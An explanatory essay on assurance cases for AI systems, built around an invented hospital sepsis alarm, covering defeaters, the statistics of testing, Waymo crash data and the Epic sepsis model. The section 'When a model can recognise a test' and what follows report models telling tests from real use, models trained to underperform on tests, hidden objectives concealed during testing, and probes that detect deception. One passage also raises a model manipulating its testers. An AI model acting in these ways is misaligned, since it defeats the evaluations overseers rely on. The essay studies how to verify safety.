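Suppose the hospital has 300 adults on its general wards and three of them develop sepsis on a typical day. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The company and the hospital identify two main hazards. The alarm may give no alert, or a late one, for a patient with sepsis. It may also give so many false alerts that nurses ignore a real one. More than 40% of patients whose sepsis progresses to septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

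The hospital decides to keep its routine observation rounds so that a patient has another chance of getting help if an alert is missed. This fits the advice in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) to trust machine-learning components as little as possible and to add simpler safeguards. The top claim is then that the alarm, used alongside routine observation rounds, is acceptably safe for adults on this hospital's general wards.

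To define "acceptably safe", the two organisations agree that the alarm must alert a nurse at least two hours before the onset of sepsis in at least 80% of cases. They also agree on a maximum of 36 false alerts a day, which is as many as the nurses think they can investigate without neglecting other patients. The model scores 300 patients every hour, or 7,200 times a day, so no more than 0.5% of its scores can lead to a false alert. A false-alert rate of 1%, which might look excellent in a test report, would mean 72 false alerts a day.

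The argument follows the AMLAS stages, except that the last claim extends to the nurses:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Requirements: the limits of 80% and 0.5% adequately control the two hazards | Hazard log; review by nurses, sepsis doctors and engineers; simulation of a day's alerts |
| Data: the records are accurate and represent the adults on these wards | Comparison of patients' ages and diagnoses; two doctors' check of 500 sepsis labels; data log |
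| Learning: the company chose and trained the model appropriately | Development log; internal test results for each candidate model |
| Verification: the model meets both limits on records its developers haven't seen | Independent test report on the hospital's own past records, with results by age and ward |
| Deployment: the installed alarm meets the requirements, and nurses can respond in time | Four-week trial with the alerts switched off; timed drills on day and night shifts; monitoring plan |

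The independent testers report that the model would have given a timely alert for 352 of 400 patients with sepsis (88%). A laboratory manager then raises a defeater, a specific doubt that would undermine a claim or a step of the argument if it were true. The hospital records each blood result under the time the nurse took the sample, but the result may not reach the record until four hours later. In the test, the model may therefore have used results before the ward would have had them.

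The testers repeat the analysis, giving the model each result only from the time it arrived. The model now gives a timely alert for 304 patients (76%), which is below the minimum. This confirms the defeater, so the verification claim is false.

To resolve the problem, the company retrains the model on records with realistic delays. The testers use a fresh set of the hospital's records, because the developers now know how the model failed on the first set. The retrained model catches 332 of 400 patients (83%), with false alerts at 0.4% of scores. The hospital also adds a check to the deployment plan so that, if results start to take longer than four hours, the software displays a warning to the wards not to rely on the alarm.

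A safety case should record doubts, failed tests and changes. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a format for these records, with fields for a defeater's rationale, its possible impact and the assumptions behind it. The records matter even more when a team dismisses a defeater, because they let a reviewer check whether the team's reason was sound.

### What Assurance 2.0 adds

In this example the hospital was lucky that the laboratory manager read the report. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter form of assurance case, whose writers must look for such problems systematically.

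Bloomfield and Rushby's first demand is that the steps of the argument be deductive wherever possible, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true as well. In many cases the sub-claims only make that claim likely. Making a step deductive often requires an extra "side claim". For the sepsis alarm, one side claim would be that missed, late and false alerts are the only significant ways the alarm can harm patients.

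Writing this down makes it easier to challenge. Nurses who trust the alarm might do their observation rounds less carefully, which would weaken the safeguard the hospital relies on. The team would have to add this hazard and find evidence about it, perhaps by comparing the rounds before and after installation. If a team can't yet support a side claim, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest marking the gap with a placeholder so that nobody forgets it. They also limit the writers of a safety case to five standard kinds of step, such as splitting a claim into parts or making a vague claim precise, each with known conditions to check.

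Evidence has to pass a harder test too. It must help to distinguish a claim from its opposite, and evidence that would probably turn up either way has little weight. Let $p$ be the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $q$ the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. One measure of weight that they describe is then:

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

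A company might claim that its model will catch at least 80% of sepsis cases at a new hospital, and offer as evidence that the model did so on held-out records from the hospitals where it was trained. A model that works at the new hospital would probably pass this test, say with a probability of 0.95. But a model that fails there might well pass too, say with a probability of 0.80, because the test records come from the same conditions as the training data. The weight of the evidence is the difference between these probabilities divided by their sum, which is only 0.15/1.75, or about 0.09. For a test on the new hospital's records, with realistic delays, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.10, which gives a weight of 0.80. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers on these judgements, but they think that even rough answers such as "low" or "high" help reviewers notice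 weak evidence.

They distinguish two kinds of defeater. The laboratory manager's doubt was an undercutting defeater, because it showed that the evidence didn't justify the claim. A ward audit in which the alarm caught only 70% of cases would be a rebutting defeater, because it would contradict the claim directly. (*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) instead calls doubts about evidence "undermining" and keeps "undercutting" for flaws in the reasoning.) To find both kinds, a separate team can write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. This team's task is easier than that of the safety case's authors, because one strong defeater is enough.

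### When to stop looking for doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby judge a finished case by whether it is indefeasible, meaning that its authors have dealt with every doubt they identified and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some smaller doubts will always remain, but the authors must have examined and consciously accepted them. The hospital might accept, for instance, that a new infection could produce symptoms that were not in the model's training data, because nurses still do their rounds and the monitoring would probably reveal a fall in performance.

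Confidence in a safety case can also be expressed as a single probability that the system is safe. If every step is deductive and the sub-claims are independent, their probabilities multiply, so five sub-claims each held with 95% confidence would give about 77% confidence in the top claim. The arithmetic is simple, but credible numbers are hard to find. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes another method, which counts how many of the identified defeaters the team has resolved. Used carelessly, this method could reward a team for not looking for defeaters, because resolving three out of three may look better than resolving eighteen out of twenty.

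One weakness of indefeasibility is that people can disagree about which doubts are credible. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, found that the framework leaves practitioners to set their own thresholds for confidence. If a significant doubt remains and nobody can reduce it, the case has failed. But someone has to decide which doubts are significant, and a company that wants to sell its alarm may dismiss doubts that the hospital would take seriously.

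### What the BIG argument adds

A safety case could meet all these demands without addressing whether it is fair to use the alarm at all. Habli and colleagues at York place the technical argument inside a larger one called BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded). BIG has an argument about the model at the bottom, one about the whole system above it, and one about ethics at the top.

For a model with a specific purpose, such as predicting sepsis, the bottom layer uses AMLAS. AMLAS starts from a known function, so it would be hard to apply directly to general-purpose models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover many of these models' capabilities only after training. General-purpose models have a separate argument, based on evidence such as capability tests, independent audits and attempts to make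 the model misbehave.

At the system layer, the designers must show that the deployed system is safe both inside and outside its operating context. For example, a seventeen-year-old might spend a night on an adult ward because the children's ward is full, and the hospital would have to decide in advance whether the alarm should run. The designers also need to know how staff work in practice. Habli and colleagues cite a study of intensive care in which official procedure required a written prescription before a nurse gave a drug, but in emergencies doctors sometimes asked nurses to give the drug first and wrote the prescription later. Software that enforced the official procedure could dangerously delay treatment.

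The central claim, at the top of the argument, is that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. In the earlier subgroup test, the model caught 91% of septic patients under eighty but only 60% of older ones. Lowering the threshold for older patients would catch more cases but also produce more false alerts, which would take nurses away from other patients. Under the BIG argument, the hospital must justify this trade-off to the people affected or their representatives. The hospital must also show that no group bears only the risks and that the alarm doesn't entrench existing inequalities.

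These ethical claims can affect safety directly. If managers punish nurses who override the alarm, for example, the nurses may stop correcting its mistakes, and the safety case can no longer rely on their judgement as a safeguard.

The top layer is also the least developed. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. Testers can count how many patients received an alert in time, but they can't test whether a gap between 91% and 60% is fair until the hospital decides how large a gap it would accept.

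## How much testing and other evidence can establish

The retrained sepsis model gave a timely alert for 332 of the 400 patients in its final test (83%), and the hospital had asked for at least 80%. The claim in the safety case applies to everyone the alarm will monitor on those wards, not only these 400 patients. Even if the 400 were a fair sample, a model that caught exactly 80% of cases in the long run would catch 332 or more about 7% of the time by luck. A reviewer who wanted the usual 95% confidence would therefore ask for more records, though the same 83% among 600 patients would have been enough.

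Both forms of assurance depend on this step from evidence to claim. A bank's validator uses a model's results on past loans to infer how it will perform on future ones, and a safety-case writer uses a test report to support a sub-claim. The step is easier to check if the claim is precise. "The alarm is accurate", for example, doesn't specify what a tester should count. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit.

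### What a test without failures shows

The best result a test can give is no failures at all, and a short calculation shows how much that proves. Suppose a system has the same probability $p$ of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

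$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, which is almost exactly −3. For small values of $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. To support a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000 uses, a team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs in $n$ trials, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about $4.7/n$, and the team needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. Supporting a claim of no more than one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 340 years for a thousand copies running continuously.

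The 95% confidence level means that a system that failed to meet the target would pass a test of this length at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that the tested system meets its target.

### When the formula doesn't apply

The sepsis alarm scores 300 beds every hour, which is 7,200 scores a day, so it would reach 30,000 in just over four days. But one patient's hourly scores aren't independent trials. In four days the alarm might score 500 different patients, of whom about 12 would develop sepsis. At three cases a day, the hospital would need about 27 years to collect 30,000 independent cases of sepsis.

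The trials must also be a random sample of real use. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this is very demanding even for modest targets, because the test must reproduce the real environment, include each situation as often as it occurs in practice, and judge every outcome correctly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that a program's reliability can differ greatly from one user to another, and that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

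A team can sometimes calculate how much stricter a test must be to allow for use outside the tested conditions. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) imagine a component that may miss no more than 0.2% of stop signs on German roads. Showing this with 99.99% confidence requires fewer than 149 misses in a test of 100,000 images, although 0.2% would be 200. They then suppose that 0.05% of the signs the component meets in use will fall outside the tested conditions, perhaps because the car has crossed into France. Because those cases are untested, they assume that the component misses all of them. This leaves 0.15% for the tested conditions, so the component may miss only about 105 signs in the same test.

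The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. If developers change the software in response to a failure, the change may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the new version except by running it for a long time without failure.

### Why testing can't demonstrate extreme reliability

Some failures of an airliner's critical systems must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

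Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Software usually gets more reliable as developers fix its bugs, but Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also found that measuring and extending this trend would not avoid impractically long testing. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

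Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what to expect from a system if the only thing known about it is that it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours is:

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. A developer's good record also gives only limited assurance. If a development method has succeeded on all $n$ earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed on the next is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After eight successes in eight projects, that chance is 90%, which is far too low for an aircraft.

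This argument has had some influence on standards. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, but includes the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the limit on how much reliability can be demonstrated depends on the system and the evidence available. They said they had never proposed a fixed ceiling, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although many readers had taken the 1993 argument to set one. Cheap computing had by then made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt about such tests is often whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that checks the results can be trusted.

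The sepsis alarm needs far less reliability than this, and testing it on a few hundred well-chosen patients provides most of the evidence needed to show that it meets its targets.

### What driverless cars have now shown

Self-driving cars fall between these extremes, because crashes are fairly common but deaths are rare for each mile driven. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to support different claims with 95% confidence. They used US figures for human drivers:

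| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the fleet has no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

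The first row uses the failure-free bound again, dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million miles to get about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time, too few to compare its injury rate with human drivers'.

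By September 2026 the cars of Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had covered 271 million miles without a driver (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That works out to about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Random variation in a count of 185 is only about 14% either way, so luck can't explain the difference. Waymo also reports 95% fewer serious crashes (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

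An outside study supports the general picture. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The study covered about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The main remaining question is whether the comparisons are fair. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in the state regulator's data that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, so a comparison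 with human-driven cars, which always carry at least a driver, will make driverless cars look safer than they are unless it adjusts for this. But empty seats can't explain fewer injuries to people outside the car, and Loupia reports that Waymo's advantage is larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

The mileage therefore strongly supports the claim that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the places where they operate. It is weaker evidence for claims about any one city. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as an exception in the IIHS results. The mileage also provides little evidence about a city with heavy snow if the cars have never driven in one.

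There is still little evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would not quite establish with 95% confidence that the cars are no worse. A single death would raise the distance required for that confidence to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a rough benchmark for a taxi service in a few cities, because it includes rural roads, lorries and motorcycles.

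Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, that test-driving couldn't prove self-driving cars safe before their release, still holds. Waymo collected most of its evidence while carrying paying passengers, so someone had to decide that carrying them was acceptable before that evidence existed.

### How earlier evidence can shorten a test

Regulators approve aircraft software without a million years of testing because they also have evidence about how engineers designed and checked it. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for combining such evidence with test results.

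Suppose an assessor is 95% confident, from examining the design, that a system contains no dangerous faults. Call this confidence $c$. If there are faults after all, they make the system fail with some unknown probability $p$ on each trial. After $n$ trials without failure, the chance that the next one fails is:

$$\frac{(1-c)\,p\,(1-p)^n}{c + (1-c)(1-p)^n}$$

The assessor doesn't know $p$ and so assumes the value that gives the highest chance of failure after $n$ clean trials. That value is about $1/n$, because a much larger $p$ would almost certainly have revealed the faults during the test, and a much smaller one would hardly ever cause a failure. The chance that the next trial fails is then about $0.019/n$, so after 10,000 clean trials it is at most about one in 500,000. Someone who started with no knowledge of the system would estimate that chance at about one in 10,000.

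Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the benefit as a factor of ten, meaning that after $n$ hours without failure, the assessor can expect another $10n$. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only a one-in-eleven chance of that. But most of the confidence comes from the starting belief. In the worst case, the test raises the chance of surviving those $10n$ hours only from 95% to about 96%.

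Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest approving a system in stages. A new aircraft type may fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, so its makers initially need confidence only for that period, and 10,000 hours of testing can provide it. A first year without failures then supports confidence in a longer second period with more aircraft, and so on. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, objects to this approach if it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it if there is a justified starting belief in the system's safety. He also notes that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical as long as the initial risk is tolerable.

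This method is hard to apply to a trained model, because nobody can be 95% confident that a model known to miss 17% of sepsis cases has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby think that the detailed understanding needed for such confidence is currently infeasible for machine learning. Such understanding may be feasible for a simple safeguard around the model, such as conventional software that sounds an alarm whenever a patient's blood pressure falls below a fixed level. Engineers could check every line of such a short program, and it could plausibly be free of faults.

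An expert may instead have partial confidence in a less ambitious claim. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) analyses this case. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. If the expert can't say how often the system would fail if that claim were wrong, the cautious assumption is that it would fail every time. The overall chance of failure is then 1% plus 99% of 0.1%, or about 1.1%, eleven times the rate in the claim. To justify a much lower figure, the expert needs to reduce the 1% doubt, because a lower claimed failure rate would make almost no difference.

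### When a model can recognise a test

All of this uses evidence about how people built the system, together with behavioural evidence, which comes from a model's outputs in tests or in use. Behavioural evidence has a further weakness with general-purpose models, which can often distinguish a test from real use. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, sorted transcripts into tests and real use. It scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper also cites work showing that developers can train or instruct language models to do badly on selected tests of dangerous abilities.

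If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the trials are no longer a sample of real use. The limit of $3/n$ then applies only to its behaviour in tests, and more tests of the same kind won't extend it to real use. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic and monitor the model after release, but monitoring may come too late if the first failure is catastrophic. The sepsis model is much less exposed to this problem because it receives only a patient's age and measurements, with no instructions or conversation that could indicate a test.

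*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural evidence cannot establish some claims. Tests can show that a model has an ability, or that its error rates for two groups differ by less than a stated amount, but they can't show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model without one.

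Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. The company's original 88% result for the sepsis alarm was fragile in the second sense, because the test used laboratory results that the ward would not yet have had.

To see how common the problem is, they compared 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments. For each one, they judged what access to a model would be needed to check its safety claims and whether independent evaluators normally get it. They rated 16 as only partly checkable and three as not checkable with the access now available: California's SB 53, the vetoed bill that preceded it, and the EU AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems. Singapore's AI Verify received the best rating, partly green, because its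 criteria are mostly things that tests can measure, such as robustness to specified inputs. They did not rate the remaining item, a United Nations resolution.

The comparison is suggestive, but the ratings depend heavily on interpretation. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also read demanding claims into some of the laws. For example, SB 53 requires developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, and Seth and Sankarapu infer that a meaningful assessment would have to rule out hidden objectives. Someone who read the law as only a duty to disclose would find a much smaller gap.

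### What evidence from inside a model adds

Mechanistic evidence comes from a model's internal computations. One common tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a pattern in the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of a language model's deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The usefulness of such a result depends on how common deception is. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99 of every 100 flagged responses would be honest.

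A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Konrad and colleagues report a clinical study by Basu and colleagues, who looked for signs of a hazard both inside a model and in its output. Detection from the internal representations was 53 percentage points better than detection from the output. A reviewer who relied on the probe might trust the model to recognise hazards, but a patient would depend on what the model reported. In this case an ordinary behavioural test gives the better measure of safety. The probe is useful for diagnosis because it suggests that the developers should work on how the model uses the information it already has.

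Seth and Sankarapu accept that a probe alone proves little and propose combining it with two other kinds of evidence. One is activation patching, in which researchers replace some of a model's internal values with values from a different input to see whether its behaviour changes. If it does, those values help cause the behaviour. The other is a comparison of the model before and after safety training to check that the training produced the pattern. An independent evaluator would repeat all three checks on secure hardware, using pass marks set in advance, and publish the result even if the model failed.

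Seth and Sankarapu think that evaluators could already do the first two checks on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Evaluators can't yet do the full set on the largest models, partly because running such models on secure hardware is still prohibitively expensive. Developers might also train a model to produce the expected internal pattern without making its behaviour any safer. Using three kinds of evidence makes this harder, but Seth and Sankarapu don't claim that it makes it impossible.

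The hospital can count the cases the sepsis alarm misses, so it has little need for mechanistic evidence except to find out why the model misses them. There is more need for it when the developer of a general-purpose model claims that the model has no hidden objectives, because counting outputs can't settle whether that is true. Seth and Sankarapu recommend that, if independent evaluators can't reproduce the mechanistic results reliably enough, governments narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

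## Should accountability attach to the model or to its use?

If the sepsis alarm misses a patient who then dies, somebody has to explain why it was acceptable to rely on it. The case for making this an explanation of the alarm's use, rather than of the trained model inside it, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a system is acceptably safe depends on how its behaviour fits a particular use.
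2. The same trained model can therefore be safe in one use and unsafe in another.
3. A model's parameters don't show why anyone should trust it in a given use.
4. So the party responsible for a use should answer for an argued claim about that use, supported by evidence.

Someone who accepts all this can still insist on testing the model, and the claim about its use will nearly always depend partly on such tests. They only have to deny that passing the tests is enough to establish that claim.

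### Where the hazards are

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe safety in terms of the harm a system may do to its environment. The hazards are in the environment, so a reviewer who examines only the system can't list them. They explain that this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself. It assesses software as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

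According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check the system against its safety requirements; the faults were in the requirements. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing's engineers had not dealt properly with that fault, so more testing against the same requirements would probably not have helped.

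One objection to attaching accountability to use is that some hazards, such as an ability to explain how to make a biological weapon, come with the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) therefore proposed that governments consider licensing the release, and potentially the development, of the most capable models. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, adds that an advanced model could do serious harm before anyone deploys it, for example by manipulating the people testing it. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, notes that product rules also miss models that a company runs only internally.

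These hazards are consistent with the first premise, because a claim about use can cover every realistic use, including misuse, and can treat testing and internal work as uses with their own hazards. But the claim then depends almost entirely on what the model can do and how well its developer contains it. For this class of hazard, the two forms of assurance therefore examine much the same thing, and only the developer can answer for it.

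Leicht's other objection is harder to answer. If smartphones damaged teenagers' mental health, no single phone or app did it, so a review of each product would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, forty hospitals might each have a sound safety case for a sepsis alarm while a generation of doctors loses practice in recognising sepsis unaided, and none of the hospitals would be accountable for that loss.

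### One sepsis model in many hospitals

The best evidence that a model's safety varies with its use comes from a hospital sepsis alarm. Epic Systems, which supplies record software to more than half of US hospitals, released the model behind it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which compared the model's scores, calculated every 15 minutes, with actual sepsis cases in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the university's health system.

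Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, only 12% of which involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time, the patients an alarm is most likely to help.

The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without. The AUC was 0.63, and random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

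Much of the gap came from what each side counted. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not itself mistaken but defined sepsis in the wrong way for hospitals' purposes. A model that predicts when doctors will recognise sepsis could help a hospital plan its beds, but it would be much less useful for warning doctors.

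Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more than 67% of cases. By then, both sides were arguing about how a hospital should use the score.

A defender of model-based assurance could argue, with some justification, that Epic's model was weak and that a proper test at the source would have exposed it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results covering 922,754 patients and found an average AUC of only 0.65. But 99.7% of the variation between sites was beyond what chance would explain. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals with over 800,000 patient encounters,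 the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
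|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because there was no blood count in the first hour | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the original at every site, but the differences between sites remained large. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The last row reflects Epic's advice to disregard scores in the first hour until a blood count is available, so how long the scores should be disregarded depends partly on how fast a hospital's laboratory works.

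Each site had fine-tuned the new version, so the four sites were running different parameters. The original version had no local fine-tuning, which makes it a fairer comparison. It ran silently in the background at the same sites, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it in August 2025. The studies show that a hospital can't assume another hospital's results will apply to its own patients. They don't show that any hospital was unsafe, because they measured predictions, not injuries.

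### Equal scores, different models

Two models with the same test score can behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The process does not determine which of these models a team will get.

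*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes fifty image classifiers that Google researchers trained with the same data and method, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. The classifiers did almost equally well on the standard test, but their results varied by orders of magnitude more on some tests with blurred, pixelated or otherwise degraded images.

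The same thing happened with medical models. The seed affected how well models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs performed on an unfamiliar type of camera, and the effect was larger than the standard results suggested. It also affected how accurately models that recognise skin conditions performed on particular skin types, although their overall accuracy was stable. In models that predict kidney injury, the seed changed how far they relied on hospital routines rather than the patient's physiology.

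*Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, explains that two models with nearly equal error can disagree sharply about particular cases. If a bank could have trained an equally accurate model that would have approved a rejected applicant, the refusal is partly an accident of training. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small but varied set of models can estimate such disagreement almost as well as a set of about two million, so checking for it need not take much computation.

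Underspecification is another reason not to rely on held-out scores alone, which supports evidence-based assurance. D'Amour and Heller want developers to write stress tests that reflect the context of use. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) works out the smallest such test that can decide between two candidates. But underspecification is also a reason not to rely mainly on records of a careful training process, because the same process can produce a good model in one run and a worse one in the next, and only tests of the actual model will reveal the difference.

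### What the parameters leave out

A model's parameters and code don't show whether to trust it. They determine its output for every possible input, but not which inputs a hospital will supply, how late those inputs will arrive or what the nurses will do with the result.

Epic's first model was a form of logistic regression, which calculates risk from a weighted sum of its inputs, so an expert with access to the weights could have read them. The inputs included antibiotics, which Wong and colleagues list among the likely reasons for the model's poor results. An inspector might have suspected from this alone that the model was following doctors' decisions instead of anticipating them, but would have needed Michigan's records to find out how often that happened there.

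*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a large set of equally good models, and cites cases in which such models gave contradictory explanations. If a hospital uses a model to raise sepsis alarms, this is a good reason not to treat the model's explanation as a discovery about sepsis. It is a weaker reason to ignore the explanation when judging a particular alarm, since the hospital is running only that model.

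Konrad and colleagues accept that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect hidden objectives. They object only to making such evidence the decisive condition for every deployment, which they call the "open-box fallacy". The third premise should therefore be limited to the claim that a model's parameters can provide some of the reasons for trusting it, but rarely enough on their own.

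### "Safe use of AI" against "safe AI"

In their October 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish "safe AI", which means making the AI itself trustworthy, from "safe use of AI", which means designing the rest of the system so that people don't need to trust the AI very much. They arrange systems by how much of the work AI does. At one end, a self-driving car uses AI to perceive its surroundings but has plenty of conventional engineering around it. Systems built for one purpose, such as logistics, come next, and their designers can identify the possible harms and work out how dependable each part must be. Products that are little more than a wrapper around a large language model follow, and general assistants that can operate a computer are at the far end.

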